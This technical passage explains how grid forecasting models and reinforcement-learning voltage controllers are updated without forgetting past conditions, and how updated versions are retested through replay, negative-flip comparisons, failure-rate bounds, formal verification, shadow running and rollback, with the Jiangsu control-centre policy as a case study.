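| Event | Forecasts | Security classifier and control policy |
|---|---|---|
| New large load | Add the expected demand by hand, then retrain after a few weeks | Retest with the load in the network model before it connects |
| New line or substation | Retest only if it changes which customers a forecast covers | Retrain the classifier and retest the policy before the opening date, with the new equipment both in and out of service |
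| Long maintenance outage | Usually no action | Retest on the reduced network; use conventional analysis or control if the model fails |
| New tariff | Watch errors by hour from the start date, then retrain | Retest if the tariff could shift the peak or reverse flows |
| New inverter settings | Usually no action | Measure how the plants now respond, update the simulator, then retest |
| Storm damage or a lockdown | Apply a temporary correction and mark the data | Retest on the current network and loads |
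| Drift alarm | Check sensors and weather inputs before retraining | Check the network model before retraining |

How large an event must be to justify action depends on the local grid. For a forecaster, the operator can estimate the cost of waiting for the next update by multiplying the missing megawatts by their hourly cost and by the hours until then, as in the data centre and factory examples. For a classifier or policy, the event's size in megawatts matters less than how much it changes the flows after each contingency or the effect of each control action. Engineers should retest the model whenever that change is larger than any in the tests it has already passed.

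## How can a controller be updated without losing what it already knows?

An update should correct what has gone wrong in a model and leave the rest alone. Engineers can adjust one number in a forecast or replace the whole model, and the more they change, the more they can break. The main methods, from least to most intrusive, are:

| Method | Data it needs | Time to react | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
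| Correct the forecast's level | A few days of recent loads | Days | It copies anomalies and misses changes that depend on the weather |
| Adapt a few coefficients with a Kalman filter | Each new measurement | Days, or one day after a known break | Badly chosen settings make it too slow or too erratic |
| Fine-tune the whole model | Weeks of recent data, plus stored rare cases | Days to weeks | The model forgets conditions missing from the new data |
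| Retrain from scratch on a revised simulator | A current network model and thousands of scenarios | Weeks, but possible before a planned change | The policy learns the simulator's errors |

Level corrections and Kalman filters suit forecasts, whose errors soon become known. For a control policy, engineers usually have to fine-tune or retrain.

### Correcting a forecast's level

The simplest update adds the average recent error to the next forecast. Heidrich, Ludwig and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptively coping with concept drifts in energy time series forecasting using profiles*, developed a more refined version. They split a load forecast into a profile, which is the typical load for each hour of the day, and a linear regression that predicts the deviation from it. The regression stays frozen. Only the profile changes, with one version for workdays and another for weekends and holidays:

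new profile = 0.7 × old profile + 0.3 × latest load

When demand jumps permanently, the workday profile reflects 30% of the jump after one workday, 83% after five and 97% after ten.

In one test, the team added 2 kW to the recorded load of a consumer on a university campus. With a fixed profile, the forecast's error was 2.09 times the error from repeating the previous week's load. Retraining every 30 days reduced this ratio to 0.70, and updating the profile without any retraining reduced it to about 0.6. The test favoured the method because the added 2 kW changed only the level of the load. But the method also did about as well as its competitors or better on three Portuguese consumers whose load had actually changed.

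A level correction fails when the change depends on the weather. In the earlier heat-pump example, a correction learned in the mild week leaves the forecast 500 MW too low when the cold spell arrives. Fast corrections also carry the effects of one-off events into later forecasts. If a factory closes for one day and load falls by 100 MW, the next workday's forecast will be 30 MW too low.

### A Kalman filter with one coefficient

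A Kalman filter can correct how strongly a forecast responds to each input as well as its level. The case with a single coefficient shows how it works. Let *x* be the frozen model's forecast, *y* the actual load and θ a coefficient that scales the forecast, so that the corrected forecast is θx. *P* is the variance of the uncertainty about θ. After each day, the filter calculates

gain K = Px / (x²P + σ²)

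new θ = θ + K(y − θx)

new P = (1 − Kx)P + Q

Here σ² is the variance of ordinary daily noise, and *Q* is the extra uncertainty about θ that engineers allow for each day.

Suppose θ is 1, the frozen model forecasts 20 GW and the actual load is 19 GW. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 GW, so σ² is 0.09, and θ is uncertain by 1%, so *P* is 0.0001. The gain is then 0.002/0.13, or 0.0154, and θ falls to 0.985. If the frozen model forecasts 20 GW again the next day, the corrected forecast is 19.69 GW, so the filter has removed 31% of the error. That share depends heavily on *P*:

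| Uncertainty about θ | P | Share of the error removed | Next forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.4% | 20.00 GW |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 31% | 19.69 GW |
| 10% | 0.01 | 98% | 19.02 GW |

If *Q* is zero, *P* shrinks with every observation. After about 225 ordinary days it falls to 0.000001, and the filter hardly reacts to new observations. A daily *Q* of about 0.00003 keeps *P* at 0.0001. Resetting *P* to 0.01 on the date of a known break makes the filter adopt nearly the whole change in a day, but also nearly all of that day's noise.

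Choosing *Q* is the hard part. Obst and colleagues had ten coefficients with 31 candidate values each, which gives some 800 trillion combinations. They searched by changing one value at a time and needed fewer than 10,000 trials.

Operators also need to know how large the forecast's error could be. Great Britain, for example, sets its reserve to cover all but four hours a year, according to de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues (2023) in *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load*. They found that the Kalman filter's uncertainty estimates were not always reliable, so they added upper and lower limits that adapt separately.

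Suppose the load should exceed an upper limit only 1% of the time, and the step size is 10 MW. The method raises the limit by 9.9 MW each time the load exceeds it, and lowers it by 0.1 MW each time the load doesn't. These changes balance when the load exceeds the limit 1% of the time. At the British standard, the load should exceed the limit only about once every three months, which leaves very little evidence to learn from.

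The team ran several step sizes in parallel and gave more weight to those that had recently done best. Adaptation substantially improved the forecasts and their limits for regional net load in Great Britain and for demand in seven US cities. Running the filter over the whole dataset took less computing than fitting the original model once.

### Fine-tuning a model

Fine-tuning can adjust all of a model's parameters. It starts from their old values and takes a limited number of small steps that reduce the error on recent data. Obst and colleagues took between 50 and 100 steps at each update. In the first month of the French lockdown, the fine-tuned model had an error of 2.78%, close to the best Kalman filter's 2.73%.

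Fine-tuning noticeably changed only the coefficients for the load one day earlier and one week earlier. Before the lockdown, demand rose from Sunday to Monday and fell from Friday to Saturday. Fine-tuning made the forecast rise and fall smaller, because the days of the week had become more alike.

Tuning also helped when the starting model was poor. Using French data to tune the model with the Italian changes cut its error in the second lockdown period from 6.09% to 1.72%.

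### Retraining on a revised simulator

Engineers retrain a policy from scratch when the network has changed too much for small adjustments. Retraining requires a current network model, realistic loads and generation, and scenarios with equipment out of service.

The simulator is the weak point because it may not match the model used in the control room. Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues (2021), in *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms*, explain that planners and control rooms traditionally use different network models. The control room's model includes every switch, while the planners' model leaves them out. Analysis of a 2011 outage in Arizona and southern California indicated that such differences can produce conflicting results. A policy trained on the planners' model could therefore encounter voltages and flows in the control room that were absent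 from its training.

A controller trained on a model without switches would also be unprepared for some failures. In a European incident that Cassiadoro and colleagues describe, a switch split one substation into two parts. Several lines overloaded, and the grid separated into two islands within 20 seconds. Engineers can't simulate that event in a model without switches. The New England model that Shi and colleagues used has a similar gap because they merged buses separated only by breakers.

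### How a policy forgets winter

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learning when a model takes in new data. It becomes a concern as soon as engineers start to update a model. Cabrera Martin and colleagues note that it is generally not a concern for models that engineers train once on a fixed dataset.

Suppose that at a load of *L* gigawatts, a policy connects *L* − 10 capacitor banks to raise the voltage. It connects none on a mild spring day at 10 GW and ten at the winter peak of 20 GW. New solar farms then raise the voltage on spring days, so the policy should now connect two reactors at 10 GW (an action of −2). The winter peak comes after dark, so it still needs ten capacitor banks.

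Engineers fine-tune the policy's two weights, a slope of 1 and a constant of −10, on spring data alone. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its effect on the action. At 10 GW the slope has ten times the effect of the constant, so it changes ten times as much, and the policy becomes 0.80*L* − 10.02. The new policy is correct in spring, but at the winter peak it connects only six banks. A test on spring data doesn't reveal the error, and the voltage problem appears months later.

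The same can happen in a neural network, because each of its thousands of weights affects the response to many conditions. Some simpler models are less prone to this. For example, if a temperature curve consists of separate pieces, updating it with data from mild days doesn't change the piece for freezing days.

There are several remedies, which give these results in the example:

| Update | Action at 10 GW (right answer: −2) | Action at 20 GW (right answer: 10) |
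|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Spring data only | −2 | 6.0 |
| Spring data with a weight penalty | −2 | 7.6 |
| Spring data with a stored winter case | −2 | 10 |
| Separate spring and winter policies | −2 | 10 |

**Weight penalties** discourage changes to the weights that matter most for old conditions. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation, minimises

error on new data + λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − old wᵢ)²

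where Fᵢ measures how important weight *i* was for the old cases and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At 20 GW, changing the slope affects the action 20 times as much as changing the constant, so its *F* is 400 times larger. The update then changes mainly the constant. The table assumes a weak penalty, which still lets the policy fit the spring data exactly. A stronger one would protect the winter response better but leave a larger error in spring. Penalties are useful when engineers no longer have the old data.

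**Replay** mixes stored cases into the new training data. Cassiadoro and colleagues point out that large events make up only a very small share of grid data, which mostly record normal operation. A random sample could easily miss these events, so engineers should choose the stored cases deliberately. The stored answers also need updating. If a new power line changes what the winter peak requires, replaying the old answer would preserve an outdated response.

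Training a separate model for each season keeps spring data from altering the winter policy. But each model has less data to learn from, and someone has to decide which one to use on a freezing day in April.

One energy study, by Heidrich and colleagues, gives some support for keeping old models. In some tests, the added load disappeared after several months. The adaptive forecasts then became less accurate for a short time, while the fixed profile immediately fitted again. The team suggests storing old profiles and restoring them when earlier conditions return. It did not test replay or weight penalties, so the case for using those methods on a grid rests more on reasoning than on results from energy data.

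### The Jiangsu controller

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes one of the few grid policies that are updated regularly inside a control centre. The team installed it at the Jiangsu Electric Power Company, in the Chinese province of Jiangsu, in November 2019. Every five minutes, the policy takes voltages and line flows from the energy management system and calculates voltage set points for five power plants around the city of Zhangjiagang, an area with 45 substations, 12 generators and about 100 lines. It is meant to keep every voltage between 0.97 and 1.07 times its nominal value, keep line flows within limits and cut transmission losses by at least 0.5%.

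The team trained the policy with soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Shi and colleagues later used for their New England outage tests. In training, the policy tries different set points for each recorded snapshot of the grid, and a power-flow program calculates the resulting voltages and losses. The team first trained several versions offline, then continued training the best one on new snapshots. They ran three training processes in parallel, with updates twice a week, and put the best model into use.

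Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020, the team collected 7,249 snapshots. The policy produced valid set points for 99.41% of them and reduced losses by 3.64% on average. In 1,019 snapshots at least one voltage was outside its limits. The policy fully corrected 1,014 of these and improved the other five. Each calculation took less than 20 milliseconds.

These figures may overstate how well the policy would handle new conditions. The team added two copies of the data, shuffled them and set aside 20% for testing. If they shuffled all three sets together, about 96% of the test cases also had a copy in the training data. Neighbouring snapshots are only five minutes apart, so even without copies many test cases would closely resemble training cases. All the data came from six weeks of one winter. The team didn't compare the updated policy with a frozen one, so the results don't show how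 much the twice-weekly updates helped.

Soft actor-critic has a built-in form of replay because it trains on a store of past attempts. The team lists typical store sizes of 100,000 to 1,000,000 attempts. If each snapshot adds ten attempts and new ones replace the oldest, a store of 100,000 covers about 35 days. By late spring it would contain no winter cases unless engineers had reserved space for them.

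*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025) reports further tests of a similar policy in a provincial control centre on the East China grid. The team trained the policy on some 6,000 of about 9,000 snapshots and tested it on the rest. It corrected every voltage violation in the test set within two attempts. A version that also aimed to reduce losses cut them by about 1%, compared with 3.64% in Zhangjiagang. The gain may be smaller partly because the existing automatic voltage control had already acted.

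Another policy managed line flows by adjusting 150 generators. The team used 51,891 snapshots from January to July 2020, a third of them for testing. The policy kept five critical corridors below 90% of their limits in at most three attempts, with generation changes of no more than 5%. The team recommends updating the training daily, based on experience rather than a comparison of intervals.

The Jiangsu policy probably only advised operators. In a precursor to this work, *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Diao, Wang and colleagues (2019) planned for operators to verify each action before carrying it out. The 2020 results come from simulating the policy's actions on real grid snapshots. A separate closed-loop pilot, meant to switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone, was still under way at the time.

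The 2025 paper describes its policies as working on top of the existing automatic controls, with a power-flow check before any action. It does not show that the power plants received the set points. It is also unclear whether either system is still running in 2026, since the latest dated snapshots in the two papers are from July 2020.

### Why trial and error belongs in a simulator

Reinforcement learning improves by exploring, or trying actions whose results are uncertain. In 2019 tests on a simulated 14-bus network, Diao and colleagues let a trained policy keep exploring at a rate of 0.1%. One random action caused a sudden drop in reward, and the policy needed several more actions to correct the voltages.

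Such a mistake is harmless in a simulator. On a real grid, a policy that acts every five minutes and explores at the same rate would take about 105 random actions a year, any of which could come during a storm or while an important line is out of service. The "online" training in Jiangsu avoided this risk by taking snapshots of the live grid and trying the actions on them in the power-flow program.

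Fixed safety limits make updating a policy less risky, because even a badly updated policy can take only actions within those limits. A safety layer predicts the effect of each action the policy proposes. If the action would push the grid outside its limits, the layer replaces it with the closest action that keeps the grid within them.

This protection depends on how accurate the prediction is. Suppose a voltage is at 1.04, its limit is 1.07, and each capacitor step adds 0.01 in the network model. The safety layer allows three steps. If each step really adds 0.015, the voltage rises to 1.085. A layer that allows for an effect of up to 0.015 permits only two steps, which keeps the voltage within its limit. Engineers therefore need to update the safety layer's network model as well as the policy, and to keep a margin for errors in that model.

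They can also limit how much an update changes the policy's actions. For example, during a new policy's first week, they might let it move each set point no more than 0.005 from the old policy's choice. Operators also need a way to switch the policy off. Cassiadoro and colleagues list manual control among the conditions for staff to accept any new control-room tool.

The log should record both the action the policy proposed and the action that reached the equipment. If it records only the proposed action and the safety layer reduces three steps to two, the next model trained on it will learn that three steps have the effect of two.

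### What old logs leave out

A log covers only the actions that the old policy took. To estimate from it how well a new policy would have performed, engineers can reweight the recorded rewards:

estimated reward = average of r × π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action *a* in state *s*. Suppose that in 1,000 hours of high load, the old policy switched a capacitor in 990 hours and changed a generator's set point in 10. If the new policy always changes the set point, its estimate depends only on those 10 hours, each with a weight of 100. If the old policy never changed the set point, the log contains no evidence about that action. Such evidence is usually missing when the old policy always takes the same action in the same state.

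Training on such a log can also make a poor action look good. Suppose ten untried actions all have a true value of zero, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest estimate will average about 15 points. A policy that picks the highest estimate will therefore tend to choose an action the model has overrated.

Engineers can keep the new policy close to the actions in the log, but this rules out larger improvements. They can also take states from the log and simulate the untried actions, as the Jiangsu team did. The log then provides realistic conditions, but all the evidence about new actions comes from the simulator. In the 2025 paper, both the policies' training and the final check on their actions depend on an accurate power-flow model, although the paper describes the policies as purely data-driven once trained.

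### Learning to adapt quickly

Meta-learning trains a model on many related tasks so that it can adapt to a new one with little data. One version looks for starting weights *w* that work well after a single small training step on each of many simulated grids. It minimises

Σ Lossᵢ(w − η∇Lossᵢ(w))

where Lossᵢ is the error on grid *i*, ∇Lossᵢ is the direction in which that error rises fastest and η is the size of the step.

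Another version gives the policy a record of its recent actions and their effects. In the earlier reactor example, a policy connected five reactors to lower the voltage by 10 kV when two would have been enough. Suppose a policy is instead trained on many grids, with reactors that each lower the voltage by 1 to 5 kV depending on the grid. It could learn to connect one reactor, observe the 5 kV drop and then connect one more. Its weights stay the same, so it adapts without forgetting anything.

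Cabrera Martin and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that meta-learning and adaptive combinations of models consistently outperform static models when both the inputs and their relation to the output change. They also noted the lack of standard benchmarks for comparing results across fields. Meta-learning prepares a grid control policy only for changes similar to those in the simulations.

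### Learning from bad measurements

A method that learns from new data can also learn from wrong data, and the faster it adapts, the larger the resulting error. In the Kalman example, suppose the true load is 20 GW but a failed meter records 10 GW. With *P* at 0.0001, the next forecast is 16.9 GW, about 3 GW too low. If engineers have just reset *P* to 0.01, the next forecast is 10.2 GW, almost 10 GW too low.

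A simple protection is to ignore errors above a threshold, such as five standard deviations, which is 1.8 GW in this example. This stops the failed meter from affecting the forecast, but it would also reject a real fall of 2 GW at the start of a lockdown. Learning should therefore pause after such an error until someone has checked the data. Control rooms already do something similar with automatic generation control. According to Cassiadoro and colleagues, it is not uncommon for that system to suspend itself after a bad value, and operators then usually dispatch generators by hand until they have solved the problem.

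Slow manipulation is harder to catch. If an attacker lowers the recorded load by a further 20 MW every day, a filter that removes 31% of each error follows the falsified data with an average error of only 65 MW. After 50 days the forecast is more than 900 MW too low, even though each error may have looked normal.

A limit on the total correction can catch this. If engineers must approve any total change in θ above 3%, learning pauses after about 33 days. They can then compare the recorded load with generation plus net imports, which the attacker may not have altered.

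Filters that remove suspect data can also discard valuable cases. The East China team's training procedure drops any snapshot for which the power-flow program finds no solution. The cause may be bad data, but the program can also fail when the grid is close to voltage collapse. Engineers should check these snapshots before dropping them. Otherwise, the policy may never train on the states where its actions matter most.

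## What must be retested before an updated controller goes live?

An updated controller needs several kinds of test because each can miss faults that another would find. Engineers can simulate a storm at any time, but the simulator may model a power plant incorrectly. A trial on the live grid uses the real plant, but a storm probably won't occur during it. Engineers start with tests that cannot affect customers and let the new version act on the grid only at the end.

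*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on the method, recommends six steps: tests on held-out scenarios, stress tests in a simulator, replay in a digital twin (a detailed software copy of the system), shadow running, release to a small part of the system, and full release. A grid controller also needs tests with real control hardware and planned network changes.

Suppose a policy chooses voltage set points for five power plants every five minutes, and has to keep every bus between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal voltage. Several solar farms have connected since its last update, and a new line will open in three months. Engineers have retrained the policy, and a conventional voltage controller serves as the fallback. The new version could go through these tests, with pass criteria that are only illustrative:

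| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Illustrative pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data | Wrong units, missing inputs, errors in present conditions | Anything that hasn't happened lately | No violation in 5,000 recent states kept out of training |
| Replay of the past year | Errors in one season or at one time of day | Conditions that the year lacked | No month with more violations than under the old version |
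| Library of stressed cases and past failures | Forgotten responses to storms and outages | Failures nobody has thought of | Success in every case that the old version or the fallback handles |
| Simulation of present and planned networks | Wrong responses after outages or on the new line's opening day | Errors in the network model | No violation after any single outage, with the new line in and out of service |
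| Hardware-in-the-loop | Delays, lost signals, failed handovers | Plants that differ from their models | Fallback takes over within 10 seconds of a lost signal |
| Shadow running | Bad live inputs, odd decisions | The effects of the policy's own actions | Eight weeks, with an explanation for every difference above 0.01 |
| Rollback drill | A slow or rough return to the fallback | Handovers in an emergency | Fallback in control within a minute, with no voltage jump above 0.01 |
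| Limited release | How real plants respond | Rare events and problems of scale | Four weeks on one plant without a violation that the policy caused |

### Tests away from the live grid

The checks on new data should begin with the controller's connections to other software. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes four checks for any new version: whether other programs can still use it, whether the existing safety rules still constrain it, whether its behaviour has become unsafe, and whether rollback still works. Even an accurate model can fail at this stage. Walter and colleagues report that PJM gave up on a model for identifying new equipment from outage tickets because each company's tickets had to be prepared differently.

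A replay needs a simulator as well as a log, because the log records only the old policy's actions. *A Reinforcement Learning-based Volt-VAR Control Dataset and Testing Environment* (Gao and Yu, 2022) provides both for local networks of 13, 123 and 8,500 buses. The replay should step through the log in order and carry equipment settings from one step to the next. Otherwise each decision starts from the old policy's settings, and the test misses errors that build up over a day.

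The test library should contain past failures, near misses and the worst cases a deliberate search can find. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, show why random cases are not enough. They trained neural networks to switch off lines that might start wildfires while keeping customers supplied. An optimiser then searched for the inputs for which the networks' decisions would cut off the most load, even after operators redispatched the power plants.

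On grids of 14, 24 and 118 buses, the search always found a case that lost more load than the worst of 100 random samples, by between 15% and 260%. It took about half a minute at most. On the smallest grid, the worst case it found combined high active power demand with low reactive power demand, which few engineers would have thought to test. The true worst case may be even worse, so a search like this can add cases to the library but cannot prove that a controller is safe.

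Simulating the planned network mainly takes computing time. A model the size of New England's has 3,400 branches. Testing the outage of each branch separately at 20 load levels, with the new line both in and out of service, requires 136,000 cases. At a tenth of a second each, they take less than four hours.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real control equipment exchanges signals with a real-time grid simulator. *Resilient Control of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes such a test, in which trained policies controlled inverters on a simulated 123-node network over a communication link. Because the team made the generators and inverters behave identically in the training and real-time simulators, the test could reveal timing and communication problems, but not a plant that responds differently from its model, as some plants did before the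 Iberian blackout. Few operators have such a laboratory, and *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (2024) calls for shared test facilities as well as internal ones.

### Why a better average is not enough

Suppose the old version fails in 100 of 10,000 test scenarios and the new version in only 60. The update looks like a clear improvement, but a comparison case by case gives a different picture:

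| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 9,880 | 20 |
| Old version fails | 60 | 40 |

The update fixed 60 failures and introduced 20. If the fixed cases were slight overvoltages on spring afternoons, and the new failures are deep voltage drops at the winter peak with a line out of service, the update has made the grid less safe. Engineers should also run the fallback controller on the same scenarios. If it handles 19 of the 20 new failures, they can retrain the policy with those cases included, or let the fallback take over whenever a line is out at high load.

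*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such new failures negative flips, and divides their number by the number of test cases to get a negative flip rate, here 0.2%. Three findings about classifiers in other fields are useful for designing the comparison:

- Training on old and new data together can still produce many negative flips, according to *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023). Replaying stored winter cases in training therefore doesn't make the comparison unnecessary.
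- *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) points out that even confident, correct predictions can flip, so a high confidence score is no protection.
- A new version can keep the right answer in a test case but lose it after a slight change to the inputs, as *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains. Engineers should therefore repeat each library case with slightly different loads and voltage readings.

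They also need to compare the new version with earlier ones, not just its immediate predecessor. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated updates to diagnostic software under a rule that tolerated a loss of up to five percentage points on either of two accuracy measures if the other improved. Each version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the measure that fell alternated with each update. Each version looked acceptable compared with its predecessor, but at that rate both measures fall by 12.5 points over 20 updates.

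In a simulation where the software first improved and then fluctuated, comparing each version only with the original performed about as badly as approving every version. The rules that controlled the decline required each version to be acceptable when compared with all earlier approved versions.

Feng and colleagues assumed constant conditions, and *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual statistical guarantees depend on this assumption. Grid engineers can partly avoid the problem of changing conditions by keeping every approved version and rerunning it on today's scenarios. Last year's scores are not a fair comparison, because the same policy might score lower on the present grid.

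### What 5,000 successes prove

Suppose the next version passes all of 5,000 independent scenarios. If its true probability of failure is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^5000

This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/5,000, or 0.06%, so that is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. (The 3 is approximately −ln(0.05).) A policy that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so zero failures in the 5,000 scenarios is still compatible with about 63 failures a year. A single failure in those scenarios would raise the bound to about 100 a year.

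| Scenarios, all passed | 95% upper bound | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 63 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 6 |
| 315,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| 3,150,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. At a tenth of a second per scenario, 315,000 scenarios take about nine hours, so computing time is rarely the obstacle. Making the scenarios independent and representative is harder.

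Consecutive snapshots of a grid are not independent. A log of 5,000 snapshots, five minutes apart, covers about 17 days. If all the snapshots from one day are so similar that they count as a single test, the upper bound on the failure rate is 16% of days, or about 59 days a year.

Drift makes the scenarios less representative. Suppose a line was out of service in 2% of last year's hours, so that 100 of the 5,000 scenarios include the outage. Success in all 100 gives an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate during that outage. If construction keeps the line out for 10% of next year, the policy will make about 10,500 decisions with the line out, and up to about 310 of them could fail without exceeding that bound. The tests give no bound for a topology missing from the scenarios, such as the grid with its new line. Likewise, the New England policy's 5,000 successes covered only ten outages,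 so they give no bound for others.

### What formal verification can prove

A test covers the cases that engineers run, whereas formal verification covers every input in a stated range. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how a leading program does this. It tries to prove that

F(x) > 0 for all x in B

where *B* gives a lower and an upper limit for each input. *F* could be the margin between a line's limit and the current that results from the network's decision.

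The program calculates a simple lower bound on *F* over the whole range. If that bound is positive, the proof is complete. If not, the program splits the range into smaller parts, where its bounds are tighter, and tries again.

For example, suppose a tiny network calculates max(0, *x*) − 0.5*x*, and engineers want to prove that the result stays below 0.6 for *x* between −1 and 1. The first term is at most 1 and the second at most 0.5, so the simplest upper bound is 1.5, which is too high to prove this. If the program splits the range at zero, it can use −0.5*x* on the left and 0.5*x* on the right. Neither exceeds 0.5, which completes the proof. Larger networks need many more splits, and the program may run out of time without an answer.

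Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues applied this method in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) to neural networks that replace a slow optimisation of power plant settings. They used grids of 57 to 793 buses, and networks with three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons each. The proofs covered every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of their nominal values. *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour* (2019) had used a 9-bus grid as an example.

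One of the networks for the 118-bus grid did not violate a generator's power limit in any of 5,000 test cases, but the verifier could not rule out a violation of up to 606 MW (assuming the usual base of 100 MVA) somewhere in the input range. When the team penalised worst-case violations during training, that figure fell to 114 MW. Both figures are upper bounds, and the true worst cases may be much smaller, because the team stopped the search after 100 or 300 seconds, depending on the grid's size.

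A second type of network predicts the voltage at every bus, from which the verifier can calculate the line flows. Its certified worst cases, as multiples of the base unit for each quantity, were:

| Grid | Line overload, ordinary training | Line overload, with penalty | Voltage violation, ordinary training | Voltage violation, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 10.96 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
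| 118 buses | 8.25 | 0.61 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 5.28 | 0.71 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 38.33 | 2.12 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

Giraud and colleagues call this the first complete verification of all operating limits for networks of this size. They calculated an upper bound for every kind of violation, but the bound was zero only for line overloads on the 57-bus grid. A guarantee that allows a voltage violation of 0.35 is not yet useful when the permitted band in the earlier example is only 0.10 wide.

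These proofs also cover only one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) stresses that a policy's correctness depends on its repeated interaction with its environment. In the earlier reactor example, each action could stay within the equipment's limits while the voltage swings grew. Proofs that cover a whole control loop exist for much smaller systems. In *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks* (2026), Pantazis, Boelen and Chong tested one on a network with five customers, whose inverters followed a simple control rule instead of a neural network.

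A proof about line flows depends on the grid as well as the neural network. Giraud and colleagues calculate the flows from a matrix that lists every connection and its electrical properties. A new line changes this matrix, so the old proof no longer applies, even if the neural network's weights haven't changed. The proof also stops applying once a load exceeds the nominal value used in it.

A proof that a neural network's set points respect the generators' own limits can remain valid after a new line is added, but it doesn't cover power flows. Engineers can run the verifier again on the new grid, although the property it checks may no longer hold. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review that also covers power-system studies, concludes that a certifiable controller needs a declared range of permitted conditions. If operators record the range, topology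 and limits with each proof, software can switch to the fallback when the grid no longer matches them.

### Shadow running, limited release and rollback

In shadow running, the new policy receives live measurements and a log records its proposed actions, while the old version stays in control. This can reveal faults that prepared data hide, such as a late reading or a sensor with the wrong sign. When Qin and colleagues tested staged upgrades on a simulated robot arm, the earlier sandbox tests missed 40% of the faults the upgrades introduced, and these appeared only in shadow running. The share on a grid could be quite different. The Jiangsu team tested its policy in a similar way.

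Engineers cannot tell from the log what would happen if the new policy were in control. Suppose a fault sets the policy's target 0.01 above the present voltage every time. During shadow running, the old version holds the voltage at 1.00, so the logged difference stays at 0.01, which would pass the criterion in the table. In control, the new policy would raise the voltage by 0.01 every five minutes and reach the limit of 1.05 after 25 minutes. To find such faults, engineers can start a simulator from a live state and let the new policy control it for several hours.

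Eight weeks of shadow running includes about 16,000 decisions but few rare conditions. If severe cold spells occur at random, on average once every five years, the chance that one starts in those weeks is about 3%. Extending the trial to six months raises that chance to only 10%, so the library has to cover these events.

In the limited release, the new policy might control one of the five plants, with changes of no more than 0.005 at a time. The other plants correct some of its mistakes, which makes the trial safer but also hides faults. Once the policy controls all five, there may be nothing left to correct its mistakes. Operators should therefore add plants gradually and simulate each stage first. Alternating the old and new versions daily is also fairer than comparing this month with last month.

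Rollback has to work before the limited release starts. In the robot simulation, it succeeded in only 79.8% of cases where a new version drifted after activation. On a grid, restoring the old software doesn't restore the old transformer and capacitor settings or recharge a battery. If the new version has connected eight capacitor steps and the fallback would connect five, removing three at once could cause a voltage jump. The fallback should start from the present settings and change them gradually.

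The previous version may also be unsuitable as a fallback. If engineers updated the policy because a new line had entered service, the old version is out of date, and the fallback must have passed tests on the new network. Operators also need to agree in advance on what triggers a rollback, such as one voltage violation caused by the policy or three safety-layer overrides in an hour.

The staged process completed 67.4% of the robot's tasks, compared with 72.9% when Qin and colleagues installed every upgrade immediately. But with immediate installation, the rate of unsafe activations rose to 60% by the sixth round of upgrades, while the staged process had no unsafe activations.

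### Retesting a controller that hasn't changed

A controller's past test results depend on both the controller and the grid, so they become out of date when a new line enters service, even if the software hasn't changed. Similarly, Ly, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) note in *Meta-model Neural Process for Probabilistic Power Flow under Varying N-1 System Topologies* that a model that estimates the spread of voltages under uncertain loads for one topology is no longer valid for another.

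*AC-Network-Informed DC Optimal Power Flow for Electricity Markets* (2024) measured how line outages affect a fast approximation of optimal power flow. The team fitted the approximation to one topology, then tested it unchanged with every single-line outage that didn't split the grid. Its cost errors rose on all three test systems, though less on the larger ones.

Engineers can use the case-by-case comparison here too, by running the same policy on the old and new networks. Any scenario that the policy handled on the old network but fails on the new one is a negative flip caused by the grid. Engineers need to repeat the library tests, the network simulations and any proofs that depend on the network. They need to repeat the hardware test only if signals, equipment or surrounding software have changed. These tests are in addition to the routine ones, whose interval is calculated from the earlier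 cost formula.

A new version of the state estimator, the safety layer or a manufacturer's inverter software should also trigger a retest, because each can change what the policy observes or what its actions do. The fallback needs testing at the same time, because even a conventional controller with fixed settings can respond too strongly or too weakly on a changed network. Operators may otherwise discover this only when they need the fallback.

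### Frequent small updates or rare large ones

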